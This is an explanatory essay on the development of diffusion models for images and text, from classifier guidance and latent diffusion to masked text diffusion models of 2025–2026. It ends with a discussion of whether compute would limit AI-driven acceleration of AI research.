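ImageNet was a harder test than CIFAR-10 because its photographs are larger and more varied. In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) suspected that diffusion models trailed GANs there because researchers had spent years refining the networks used in GANs, and because GANs could sacrifice variety for quality. BigGAN did this by avoiding extreme values in its random input. The obvious equivalents for diffusion models, such as adding less noise during sampling, only made the images blurry.

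They first improved the network by using self-attention at three resolutions instead of one, adding more attention heads (parallel copies of the attention calculation) and borrowing a building block from BigGAN. These changes lowered the FID on ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels from 13.21 to 10.21. With the improved network, diffusion models beat GANs on LSUN without any steering, scoring an FID of 1.90 for bedrooms, compared with 2.35 for StyleGAN, and 5.57 for cats, compared with 7.25 for StyleGAN2.

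To trade variety for quality, Dhariwal and Nichol used a classifier to shift the mean of each reverse step:

mean = μ + s · Σ · ∇ log p(y | xₜ)

Here μ and Σ are the mean and variance that the diffusion model predicts, and p(y | xₜ) is the probability that the classifier assigns to the desired class y. The 2015 formula was μ + Σ · ∇ log r(x), so the classifier replaces r and the only new symbol is the scale s. Dhariwal and Nichol credit the 2015 paper and repeat its derivation. They trained the classifier on noisy images because it is given noisy images during sampling.

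In a model trained without labels, a guidance scale of 1 produced images that the classifier assigned to the intended class with about 50% probability, but that did not look like that class. A scale of 10 raised the probability to nearly 100% and made the images convincing. Multiplying the gradient by a scale s is the same as raising the classifier's probability to the power s. If the classifier is 90% sure that one image shows a corgi and 45% sure about another, guidance favours the first by a factor of 2 at a scale of 1 and by a factor of about 1,000 at a scale of 10.

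The next table gives the results for ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels. Precision is the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and recall is the share of real images that resemble generated ones, so recall measures variety. BigGAN-deep is a version of BigGAN with more layers.

| Model | Guidance scale | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, trained without labels | None | 26.21 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
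| Diffusion, trained without labels | 10 | 12.00 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Diffusion, trained with labels | None | 10.94 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Diffusion, trained with labels | 1 | 4.59 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Diffusion, trained with labels | 10 | 9.11 | 0.88 | 0.32 |
| BigGAN-deep | – | 6.95 | 0.87 | 0.28 |

At this size, the diffusion model scored worse than BigGAN-deep without guidance but better with it, and the guided model also covered far more of the variety in the data. At 512 by 512 pixels, guidance lowered the diffusion model's FID from 23.24 to 7.72, compared with 8.43 for BigGAN-deep. At 128 by 128, the unguided model roughly matched BigGAN-deep, at 5.91 against 6.02, and guidance lowered its FID to 2.97.

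Guidance also needed little compute. For the 256-pixel model, training the classifier took 46 V100-days (days of work for one V100 graphics card), about 5% of the 916 needed to train the diffusion model. With guidance, the model reached an FID of 7.95 after 500,000 updates, better than the 10.94 it reached without guidance after about four times as many. The idea had been in print since 2015, and a classifier trained on noisy images needs no special hardware, but until 2020 no diffusion model was good enough to be worth guiding.

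### Training compute compared with GANs

Dhariwal and Nichol also compared training compute, in V100-days:

| Images | GAN | GAN compute | GAN FID | Diffusion compute | Diffusion FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN horses | StyleGAN2 | 130 | 3.84 | 116 | 2.57 |
| LSUN cats | StyleGAN2 | 115 | 7.25 | 92 | 5.57 |
| ImageNet 128 × 128, short run | BigGAN-deep | 64–128 | 6.02 | 63 | 5.67 |
| ImageNet 128 × 128, full run | BigGAN-deep | 64–128 | 6.02 | 530 | 3.09 |
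| ImageNet 256 × 256, full run | BigGAN-deep | 128–256 | 6.95 | 962 | 4.59 |
| ImageNet 256 × 256, with upsampling | BigGAN-deep | 128–256 | 6.95 | 249 | 4.15 |

The BigGAN compute figures are rough, because Dhariwal and Nichol had to convert them from approximate training times on Google's chips. Even so, diffusion models were already somewhat ahead of GANs with similar training compute, and more compute widened the lead rather than creating it. Upsampling, in which one diffusion model generates a small image and another enlarges it, gave a better result than the full 256-pixel run with about a quarter of the compute. Sampling remained a disadvantage because even the fast setting needed 25 passes per image, while a GAN needed one.

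These runs were still far larger than those of 2020. The published training speeds imply about 3,400 exaFLOP for the full 256-pixel diffusion model, roughly 900 times as much as the CIFAR-10 model of Ho and colleagues. Training the 256-pixel model on a single Titan X would have taken about 36 years. The short run at 128 by 128 pixels took only about 210 exaFLOP, slightly less than the 2020 bedroom model, and was enough to beat BigGAN-deep. A large company could have done that short run in 2015 if it had known what to train.

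### Guidance without a classifier

Classifier guidance follows a classifier's gradient during sampling. This is also a standard way to make adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool a classifier. FID and the Inception score also depend on a classifier, so guidance might have improved these scores partly by fooling it. To test this, Ho and Salimans (2022) removed the guiding classifier in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*.

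They trained one network to predict noise both with and without a class label, by hiding the label in a random 10% or 20% of the training examples. During sampling, the network makes both predictions and the program combines them:

ε̃ = (1 + w) · ε̂(xₜ, c) − w · ε̂(xₜ)

Here c is the label and w is the guidance strength. The formula takes the prediction with the label and moves it further away from the prediction without one. It follows from Bayes' rule, under which the probability of a label given an image is proportional to p(x | c) / p(x). The gradient of that probability's logarithm is the difference between two scores, both of which the network can estimate.

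If the network predicts noise of −0.5 with the label and −0.4 without it for the earlier pixel at 0.089, the implied clean values are 204 and 192 on the 0–255 scale. With w = 3, the combined prediction is −0.8, which implies a clean value of 240. Guidance amplifies the label's effect on the prediction, which may be why strongly guided images have unnaturally saturated colours.

On ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels, with 256 steps, the trade-off looked like this:

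| Guidance strength w | FID (lower is better) | Inception score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.27 | 82 |
| 0.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 1 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 4 | 21.53 | 421 |

A little guidance gives the best FID. Stronger guidance keeps raising the Inception score, but the FID gets worse as the images become more alike. Classifier-free guidance reached a best FID of 2.43, better than the 2.97 of classifier guidance. Its sampler never used a classifier's gradient, so good scores don't require an adversarial attack on a classifier. This makes it less plausible that classifier guidance owes its scores to such an attack, though it doesn't rule it out.

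Ho and Salimans describe the method as a one-line change to training and another to sampling. Its drawback is that every sampling step needs two passes through the network. With 128 steps, which takes about as many passes as classifier guidance, the FID was 3.04, slightly worse than with a classifier. They also warn that the loss of variety could do harm where some kinds of data are already underrepresented.

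### Diffusion on compressed images

The next step was an idea for saving compute. The simple loss gives invisible details less weight, but the network still has to process every pixel at every step. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) handled those details separately.

Rombach et al. first trained an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses an image and reconstructs it. To keep the reconstructions sharp, they added a loss based on perceived similarity and, as in a GAN, another network trained to distinguish reconstructions from originals. They then trained an ordinary diffusion model, with noise prediction and the simple loss, on the compressed images. To generate a picture, the diffusion model produces a compressed image and the autoencoder expands it in a single pass.

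A 256 by 256 pixel photograph contains 196,608 colour values. Shrinking each side by a factor of 4 leaves 12,288 numbers, and shrinking it by a factor of 8 leaves 4,096. In tests on ImageNet, factors from 4 to 16 worked well, but a factor of 32 lost too much of the picture.

In one of these tests, each model trained for two million updates on one A100, a graphics card about 2.2 times as fast as a V100 for this work. The model that worked directly on pixels ended up with an FID 38 points worse than the one using a factor of 8, but it processed only 7 images per update, while the compressed one processed 64. The test therefore shows how much compression improved results on one card, but not how much it would improve them for the same number of training examples.

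The comparison with the full-sized ImageNet models is more useful:

| Model, ImageNet 256 × 256 | Training compute in V100-days | FID without guidance | FID with guidance | Images per second with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dhariwal and Nichol | 916, plus 46 for the classifier | 10.94 | 4.59 | 0.07 |
| Rombach and colleagues | 271, plus 29 for the autoencoder | 10.56 | 3.60 | 0.4 |

Without guidance, the two models have about the same FID, so compression cut the training compute by roughly two thirds without reducing quality. The compressed model's better score with guidance is probably due more to classifier-free guidance than to compression. On some datasets, compression did worsen the FID. For LSUN bedrooms, the compressed model used about a quarter of the compute but had an FID of 2.95 instead of 1.90.

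Rombach and colleagues worked at universities in Munich and Heidelberg and report training on a single A100. A run of 271 V100-days would take about four months on that GPU. Huszar had suggested a similar combination in 2015, but the autoencoder that Rombach's group used relied on several years of work on GANs and image compression.

### Text prompts and the arrival of scale

To follow written instructions, a network has to learn from captioned images how words relate to pictures. Rombach and colleagues trained a version with 1.45 billion parameters on LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images from the web, roughly 8,000 times the size of CIFAR-10's training set. They fed the text into the U-Net through cross-attention, which lets every part of the image use every word of the prompt.

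Classifier-free guidance worked for captions as well as for class labels. On COCO, a set of captioned photographs usually used to test text-to-image models, it lowered the model's FID from 23.31 to 12.63. This was close to the 12.24 of GLIDE, an OpenAI diffusion model with 6 billion parameters. OpenAI's DALL·E 2 paper, *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022), cites earlier work that found classifier-free guidance better for text than guidance from CLIP, a network that measures how well an image fits a caption.

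DALL·E 2 used CLIP differently. CLIP turns captions and images into lists of numbers that are similar when the two match. One model in DALL·E 2 predicts an image's numbers from its caption, and a diffusion model turns them into a picture. According to *Image Generation Models* (2026), CLIP was trained on roughly 650 million captioned images. Much of DALL·E 2's ability to handle language therefore came from a large training run that did not involve diffusion.

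The same is true of Google's Imagen, which encodes prompts with T5-XXL, a large language model trained only on text. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022) reports that enlarging the language model improved both the images and their match to the prompt much more than enlarging the diffusion model did. Imagen reached an FID of 7.27 on COCO without training on it.

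Stable Diffusion, released in August 2022, scaled up the work of Rombach and colleagues. Its model card lists 150,000 hours of training on A100s. At the same conversion rate of 2.2, that is nearly 14,000 V100-days, about 46 times the compute used to train the ImageNet model and its autoencoder. Compression had reduced the compute needed for each training example, and the developers used the difference to train on many more examples.

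Data and compute therefore mattered mainly when researchers went from generating images in a fixed list of classes to generating them from arbitrary text descriptions. In 2015, no university group could have afforded a training run of that size, and the collections of captioned images did not exist yet.

### Image and video generation in 2026

The methods of 2020 to 2022 are still standard. The overview *Generative Models* (August 2026) explains classifier-free guidance and describes its results as significantly better than those of classifier guidance. *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (June 2026) builds on the fact that DDIM's starting noise fully determines the image, and attempts to recover that noise from a finished image. Video generators also use these methods, and *Survey of Video Diffusion Models* (2025) presents classifier-free guidance as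 Ho and Salimans formulated it.

Other methods also work, however. In March 2025, OpenAI built an autoregressive image generator into ChatGPT. GANs also remained competitive on image quality for some time after researchers had largely moved on from them. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Image Synthesis with GANs* (2023) compared StyleGAN-XL, with 166 million parameters, to a diffusion model with 675 million and found their results comparable, while the GAN was faster. Rombach and colleagues had argued that GANs do best on images of limited variety and don't scale easily to more complex data. If they were right, diffusion models took over more because their training stayed stable as the data became more varied than because their best pictures were better.

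## Diffusion for text, which took until 2025

The 2015 paper defined diffusion for continuous values, such as pixels, and for binary digits. The continuous version led to competitive image generators in five years. The binary version led to diffusion models for text, but it took about ten years to produce one that could compete with conventional language models. Those are autoregressive, meaning they write one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, from left to right.

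### Noise on discrete symbols

Gaussian noise can change a pixel slightly, from 204 to 203, but a bit can only be 0 or 1. At each step, the binary version therefore has a small probability β of replacing each bit with a random one, so a small step changes few bits. To reverse a step, a network estimates the probability that each bit should flip.

Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues tested this on sequences of 20 bits in which every fifth bit is 1 and the rest are 0. Only five such sequences exist, so a perfect model gives each a probability of one fifth and scores log₂(1/5), or −2.322 bits. Their model scored at least −2.414, or a typical probability of about 0.188 instead of 0.2. Independent random bits with the right share of ones score −14.438. The near-perfect result showed that the mathematics worked, but the task was far easier than modelling photographs, let alone language.

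In 2015, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues used a fixed noise schedule for their binary model. Because a bit either flips or stays the same, they could not use gradients to adjust the schedule, so they chose one that erases an equal share of the original at every step.

Emiel Hoogeboom and colleagues extended flipping to larger sets of symbols in early 2021. Later that year, Austin, Johnson and colleagues described the forward process in *Structured Denoising Diffusion Models in Discrete State-Spaces* (2021) with a table that gives, for each pair of symbols, the probability that the first turns into the second. This let them compare different kinds of noise. Flipping might turn "the cat sat on the mat" into "the cat sat seven the mat". Masking replaces the word with a blank that remains until the end of the forward process. The blanks show the network which words are missing, whereas with flipping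 it first has to identify the wrong words.

They also tried noise that favours similar symbols, meaning words with related uses or, for images, neighbouring brightness levels. Lower is better in every column:

| Noise | Wikipedia text, bits per character | News sentences, perplexity | CIFAR-10, FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping to any symbol | 1.61 | 137.9 | 51.27 |
| Changing to a similar symbol | 1.59 | 149.5 | 15.30 |
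| Masking | 1.45 | 76.9 | 41.28 |
| Autoregressive model of similar size | 1.37 | 43.6 | – |

Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each position. The news sentences come from the One Billion Word benchmark.

Corrupting data by replacing values with similar ones helped a great deal with images but hardly at all with text. Text may have been harder partly because a related word can give little information about which word belongs in the sentence, whereas a slightly wrong brightness is still a good guide to the original. Masking was clearly the best choice for text, but it still performed well below the autoregressive model.

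### A weighted masked-word loss

*Discrete Diffusion Modeling by Estimating the Ratios of the Data Distribution*, by Lou, Meng and Ermon (2023), adapted the score to discrete data. The score is a gradient, which discrete text doesn't have, so the network instead estimates the ratio of the text's probability after one token is changed to its probability before. The normalising constant cancels in this ratio, as it does in the score. On the news benchmark, the model reached a perplexity of 32.79.

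The next simplification was specific to masking. Sahoo, Gokaslan and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language Models*, built two facts into the reverse process: visible tokens never change, and finished text contains no blanks. Suppose a share t of the tokens is blank, and the next reverse step should lower that share to s. Each blank should then be filled with probability (t − s)/t. The model fills blanks at exactly this rate too, so its step can differ from the correct one only in which token it puts there. The KL divergence for one blank is therefore

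(t − s)/t · [−log p(correct token)]

Adding up infinitely many tiny steps gives the whole variational bound as

L = average over t of (1/t) · Σ −log p(correct token | visible text)

where the sum runs over the blanks and t is drawn evenly between 0 and 1. If 10% of a 100-token text is blank, about ten tokens count, each with a weight of 10. If half of it is blank, about 50 tokens count, each with a weight of 2. Every masking level therefore has the same total weight.

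This is almost the loss Google used in 2018 to train BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. BERT is trained with a fixed share of the text hidden, while a diffusion model must be trained with every share from almost none to all of it. According to Sahoo and colleagues, Austin and colleagues had noted in an appendix that their bound reduces to a weighted loss of this kind, but did not train with it.

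The simplification looks like a repeat of 2020, but an ablation by Sahoo and colleagues shows that it contributed much less. They trained a model with an objective mathematically equivalent to the one from 2021, using their own network and training recipe. The table compares each diffusion model with the autoregressive model from the same study, because the two studies split text into tokens differently:

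| Diffusion model | Perplexity, at most | Autoregressive model | Diffusion perplexity is higher by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin and colleagues, 2021 | 76.9 | 43.6 | 76% |
| 2021 objective with the 2024 recipe | 28.51 | 22.32 | 28% |
| 2024 objective and recipe | 27.04 | 22.32 | 21% |

Most of the gap closed before the new objective was added. Sahoo and colleagues were surprised to find that the recipe contributed most. It included a larger vocabulary, a more modern Transformer, a numerically stable way of computing the loss, and a more even choice of masking levels during training. Earlier researchers had dismissed the 2021 method partly because of how they had implemented it.

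*Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a later, closer parallel to the simple loss. It drops the factor 1/t, so every blank counts equally and lightly masked texts count for less. As in 2020, the result is no longer a bound on the likelihood. Researchers adopted it mainly because it makes training less erratic. None of the results here shows an improvement close to the fourfold drop in FID that the simple loss brought for images.

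### LLaDA and the step to billions of parameters

All these models were small, with around 100 million parameters. In February 2025, Nie, Zhu and colleagues presented LLaDA, a masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, in *Large Language Diffusion Models*. They trained it from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens, which took 130,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. The usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token gives about 110,000 exaFLOP, around 30,000 times the compute of the 2020 CIFAR-10 model. They trained the full-size model only once, without tuning its settings.

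LLaDA's network is an ordinary Transformer, except that each position can use the text on both sides. To write an answer, LLaDA starts with a row of blanks and predicts all of them at once. It keeps the most probable predictions, blanks out the rest, and repeats.

The following scores are percentages on standard tests, before any training to follow instructions. The Qwen2.5 scores come from a different evaluation, so they are less directly comparable:

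| | LLaDA 8B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Diffusion | Autoregressive | Autoregressive |
| Training tokens | 2.3 trillion | 15 trillion | 18 trillion |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.9 | 65.4 | 74.2 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 70.7 | 53.1 | 85.4 |
| Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | 72.5 | 79.1 | 80.2 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 33.5 | 34.2 | 57.9 |

LLaDA was roughly level with Llama 3, Meta's model from 2024, despite training on less than a sixth as many tokens. But the training data also differed, which Nie and colleagues suspect explains many of the differences in results in both directions, so the comparison doesn't show that diffusion learns more from each token. In a fairer comparison, they trained autoregressive models on the same data as LLaDA and found similar results for similar compute on six tests, although the larger models differed somewhat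 in size.

In one test, LLaDA was better than OpenAI's GPT-4o at giving the line before a given line of a famous Chinese poem, with 42.4% accuracy compared with 34.3%. GPT-4o was far better at giving the line after it, with 82.7% compared with 48.8%. LLaDA's advantage follows from its method, because a masked model is trained to fill blanks anywhere in a text, while an autoregressive model is trained to predict in only one direction.

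### The extra compute that diffusion needs

That flexibility requires more training compute. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* that the masked diffusion bound equals the average likelihood over all possible orders of revealing the tokens. The network has to learn to predict text in any order, and most orders are harder than left to right. An earlier study found that masked diffusion needed about 16 times as much training compute as an autoregressive model to reach the same likelihood. Nie and colleagues cite a factor of 64 for models that add Gaussian noise to numerical representations of words.

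Wang and colleagues trained about 1,700 models to measure the gap again. The factors below apply to runs of 100 exaFLOP:

| Diffusion model | Compute needed, relative to an autoregressive model |
|---|---|
| Whole text at once, scored with the bound | 17.8 times |
| The same models, scored with their exact likelihood | 12.8 times |
| Blocks of 32 tokens | 9.6 times |
| Blocks of 32, with a separate network part for finished text | 7.8 times |
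| Blocks of 8, with the same separation | 4.6 times |
| Blocks of 4, with the same separation | 3.0 times |

The first reduction comes from better measurement, because the exact likelihood scores each model in the order in which it would really fill the blanks. The later reductions come from design changes that also make the model more like an autoregressive one. Block diffusion writes the blocks from left to right and uses diffusion only within each block, so blocks of one token would make it autoregressive. *Auto-Regressive Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) goes further in this direction and reports a hybrid with a perplexity of 22.36 on the news benchmark, slightly better than the 22.83 of an ordinary Transformer.

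Diffusion models may do better than autoregressive ones when data is scarcer than compute. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) cites studies in which diffusion models overtook autoregressive ones when both trained repeatedly on a limited amount of text. One likely reason is that each pass hides different words, so the diffusion model has new predictions to learn from in the same text.

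### Fast commercial models in 2025 and 2026

The main commercial attraction of text diffusion is speed. An autoregressive model needs one pass through its network per token, while a diffusion model can fill in several tokens per pass. Doing so reduces accuracy, because tokens chosen in the same pass may not fit together. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "she sell", which mixes "she sells" with "they sell".

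Google DeepMind introduced Gemini Diffusion in May 2025 as an experimental research model, according to *Uniform Diffusion Models Revisited* (2026). The start-up Inception sold the first commercial diffusion language model, Mercury. Inception's chief executive, Stefano Ermon, co-wrote the 2019 paper on score-based image generation. In October 2026, Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* introduced Mercury 3, which is more than 40 times as large as the first Mercury and writes 1,068 tokens per second on Nvidia chips. Mercury 3 outscores GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, two autoregressive models built for speed, across a range of tests and runs four to eight times as fast.

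Models with downloadable weights have grown as well. *LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) scaled diffusion language models to 100 billion parameters. In June 2026 Google released a 26-billion-parameter model, which O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026) describe in *DiffusionGemma* as up to four times faster. Google's model uses flipping instead of masking, as the binary model of 2015 did. Masking gives better perplexities, but a masked model normally can't revise a word it has filled in. A model trained on flipping can change any word at any step. Nvidia's Nemotron diffusion models have up to 35 billion parameters and, according to Kuleshov and colleagues, produce about two to eight times as much text per second as comparable autoregressive models at similar quality.

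Google and Nvidia built these models from the weights of finished autoregressive models, so the results depend heavily on the compute used to train those earlier models. Kuleshov and colleagues note that nobody has yet trained a text diffusion model with as much compute and data as the leading autoregressive ones. Text diffusion models compete with fast, inexpensive models, but it is not yet known whether they can match the strongest ones.

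### Comparison with the delay for images

Until 2020, the two delays probably had much the same cause, since few people were working on diffusion of any kind. Neglect explains less of the delay in text after that. People who knew the image method well moved to text within about a year of its success, but a competitive model still took until 2025. Jonathan Ho, who led the 2020 work on images, co-wrote the 2021 paper on discrete diffusion, and Ermon co-wrote the 2023 one.

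The simplified objective of 2024 also helped text less than the simple loss had helped images, lowering perplexity by only about 5%. This may be partly because the simple loss gives less weight to image detail that nobody can see, and text has no such detail.

The choice of measure also matters, because researchers judged the image models mainly by appearance and the small text models by likelihood. The simple loss made the image model's likelihood slightly worse, so the 2020 breakthrough would not have looked like an advance by the standard used for text.

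Autoregressive language models were also much stronger competitors to diffusion than GANs had been. They train stably, optimise the likelihood directly, and still need less compute than diffusion models to reach a given likelihood. By 2025, a new language model had to compete with systems trained on trillions of tokens.

The comparison suggests that images were an unusually favourable case. A sound method with a simple objective may still need far more compute before anyone has a reason to use it. But the comparison can't show how much of the delay for text was due to compute, because the data, the measure of success and the strength of competing methods also differed between images and text.

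Not all the progress on text depended on scale, either. The 2024 model with a perplexity of 27.04 took roughly 22 exaFLOP to train, about six times as much as the 2020 CIFAR-10 model and less than Oxford's six VGG networks of 2014. A well-equipped university group could have trained a model of that size once the Transformer existed. With better engineering, the 2021 objective would have come most of the way to that result three years earlier.

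## What the case shows about compute as a limit on AI research

Some researchers think that if AI systems took over AI research, they could set off a software intelligence explosion even if the stock of chips stayed the same. The systems would improve the algorithms behind AI, the improved systems would do better research, and progress would accelerate. Others expect a shortage of experiments to hold progress back. Diffusion models offer some support for the first view, since the simple loss made a large difference in an experiment that took hours. But most of the systematic evidence comes from language models, where the largest gains seem to have grown with the size of the training run.

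### The economic argument for a bottleneck

The more precise version of the sceptical argument borrows a formula that economists use to relate a factory's output to its labour and machinery. Forethought applies it to AI research:

Y = (½ · K^ρ + ½ · L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of progress in AI software, K is compute and L is research labour, all relative to today. The parameter ρ sets how well labour can replace compute. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so with K fixed at 1 the pace can never exceed (½)^(1/ρ). The ceiling depends heavily on ρ:

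| ρ | Pace with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With 1 million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | None |

Forethought quotes a passage in which Epoch AI pointed to an estimate for US manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. If AI research worked the same way, even an unlimited number of researchers would speed up progress less than sixfold. Economic estimates of ρ range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the maximum speed-up between 2-fold and 100-fold.

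Forethought doubts that these estimates apply to AI research. Economists often measured them where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while AI could multiply research labour many thousandfold. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of having workers who think better or faster. And over longer periods, firms adapt how they work to their new mix of labour and machinery, which moves ρ closer to zero.

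Another reply is that research needs compute only to run experiments, and better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment takes. The DDIM sampler, for example, cut the compute needed to generate images for an FID score to about a tenth.

A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter. Forethought responds that such experiments have become rarer over the past decade, because the largest runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. Josephson thinks this overlooks how much "small" experiments have grown. At a leading laboratory, one may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, Nvidia's data-centre chips, which is far more compute than a few years ago. That growth would stop if the stock of chips were fixed.

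Forethought's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, largely because it judges that unlimited, extremely capable researchers would speed up progress at least tenfold, and probably more than thirtyfold. For values of ρ in that range, the bottleneck hardly matters at first, but with 1,000 times the labour, the results at the two ends already differ by a factor of three.

The two sides' forecasts differ less than their arguments do. Forethought gives a 10–40% chance that, within a year and without more hardware, better software could match the effect of a 100,000-fold increase in training compute. An Epoch AI newsletter essay, whose author expects strong compute bottlenecks, puts the chance of progress that large at about 15%.

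### Gains that grow with the training run

Epoch AI's essay also describes a limit that the formula leaves out. Some improvements help mainly in large training runs, so even if inventing them takes few resources, they bring little benefit unless training compute keeps growing.

Researchers compare methods by their compute-equivalent gain. A new method has a gain of 10 if the old one needs ten times as much training compute to reach the same result. Using data on hundreds of language models, Anson Ho and co-authors estimated that better algorithms brought a total gain of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues then used experiments to find out where that gain came from.

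One study started with a small Transformer and changed one component at a time, such as the optimiser or the way the network encodes word positions. Most of these changes had a gain of less than 2x. The study also compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. At small scale, all the changes together, including the switch from LSTMs, had a gain of only 7.9x, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7x.

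They then trained both kinds of network at several sizes, up to 29 million parameters for Transformers and 20.5 million for LSTMs. The Transformer's gain over the LSTM grew with compute, from 7.9 to 29 within the range of the experiments. They extrapolated to about 13,000 exaFLOP, their figure for notable models in 2023:

| Source of the gain | Estimated gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| Switch from LSTMs to early Transformers | 352 |
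| Better division of compute between model size and training data | 3.7 |
| Changes whose gain does not depend on scale | 2.6 |
| All of these combined | About 3,360 |

The first two gains depend on scale and make up 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain.

Epoch AI's essay points out that the experiments were tiny, so the large figures depend on extrapolating by roughly five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues also found little published guidance on scaling up LSTMs, so better tuning might narrow the gap. The essay suggests that better training data explains much of the progress instead. DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate a larger one, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of its training compute, not counting the compute used to train the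 larger model. If data is the main source of progress, researchers might be able to improve models a great deal without larger training runs.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* examines what scale dependence would mean, using larger figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' study. Algorithmic efficiency improved by an estimated factor of 21,400 when training compute grew as it did historically, but would have improved by a factor of only 155 with compute held at 1 exaFLOP. At that fixed level, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7, and nearly all of the progress would have come from the switch to Transformers.

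Scale dependence is a reason to expect slower progress if the number of chips stops growing, but the notes also describe how it could make a software explosion more likely. If each level of compute makes useful some improvements that were useless below it, a research workforce that starts with very large computers may find many that nobody has looked for yet. Past progress on smaller machines would then be weak evidence of what is possible.

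### Whether small experiments can reveal a large gain

An improvement that grows with scale can still be visible in a small experiment. Gundlach and colleagues found the gain of 7.9 at a level of performance that a Transformer reaches with about 0.001 exaFLOP, less than 1/3,000 of the compute used for the 2020 CIFAR-10 diffusion model. Someone with one graphics card could have seen that the Transformer was better, but not that its lead would grow so much.

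The harder cases are improvements that look useless or harmful until the model is large. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, looked for them by training small versions of GPT-2 in two sizes. They classified changes to language models as compute-independent if they help about equally at any scale, and compute-dependent if most of the benefit appears at large scale. The table gives the compute-equivalent gains, where anything below 1 means that the change made training less efficient:

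| Change | Classification | About 50 million parameters | About 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embeddings | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both of these plus FlashAttention | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The results fit the classification only loosely. As size increased, the compute-dependent changes improved but never beat the baseline, and the combined gain of the supposedly compute-independent changes fell by half. The two model sizes were also close together, and the runs stopped long before training was complete. Multi-query attention mainly saves memory when a trained model generates text, and sparse attention mainly helps with very long texts, so a test of training efficiency on small models could not show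 their main benefits.

Josephson, who co-wrote the study, concludes that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, and that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain. His evidence that these advances need compute to be useful is stronger than his evidence that they need it to be invented. Sanderson and colleagues classify an advance by the scale at which its benefits become clear, and note that researchers may first find a compute-dependent advance in small experiments. Multi-query attention, for example, took little compute to develop. Its 2019 paper tested it mainly on small models, where saving memory mattered little, so its value became obvious only when models grew.

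### How much compute inventions have taken

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the cost of inventions directly. He listed 36 innovations used in training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading language models with published designs. For each, he went back to the original paper and added up the compute for the experiments it reported. The table gives some of his figures, with a comparable estimate for the 2020 diffusion paper:

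| Innovation | Purpose | Compute for the published experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2016) | Splitting text into tokens | 9 exaFLOP |
| Transformer (2017) | Network design | 40 exaFLOP |
| AdamW (2018) | Optimiser | 18 exaFLOP |
| RMSNorm (2019) | Keeping activations at a steady scale | 137 exaFLOP |
| ZeRO (2020) | Spreading a model's memory over many chips | Negligible |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Computing attention faster | 622 exaFLOP |
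| **Diffusion model (2020)** | **Image generation** | **About 800 exaFLOP** |

A quarter of the 36 innovations needed almost no computation, often because they do the same mathematics more efficiently and so can be checked without a full training run. Some of these still need many chips at once. Barnett calculated that researchers limited to the compute used to train GPT-2 could have developed about half of the innovations, and that researchers limited to eight H100s could also have developed about half.

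Half of the innovations may not account for half of the progress, since a few inventions produced most of the gain. But the Transformer, the largest contributor in Gundlach and colleagues' analysis, is among the innovations that required less compute. Its published experiments used about as much compute as Oxford's six VGG networks of 2014, and ran on a single machine with eight graphics cards.

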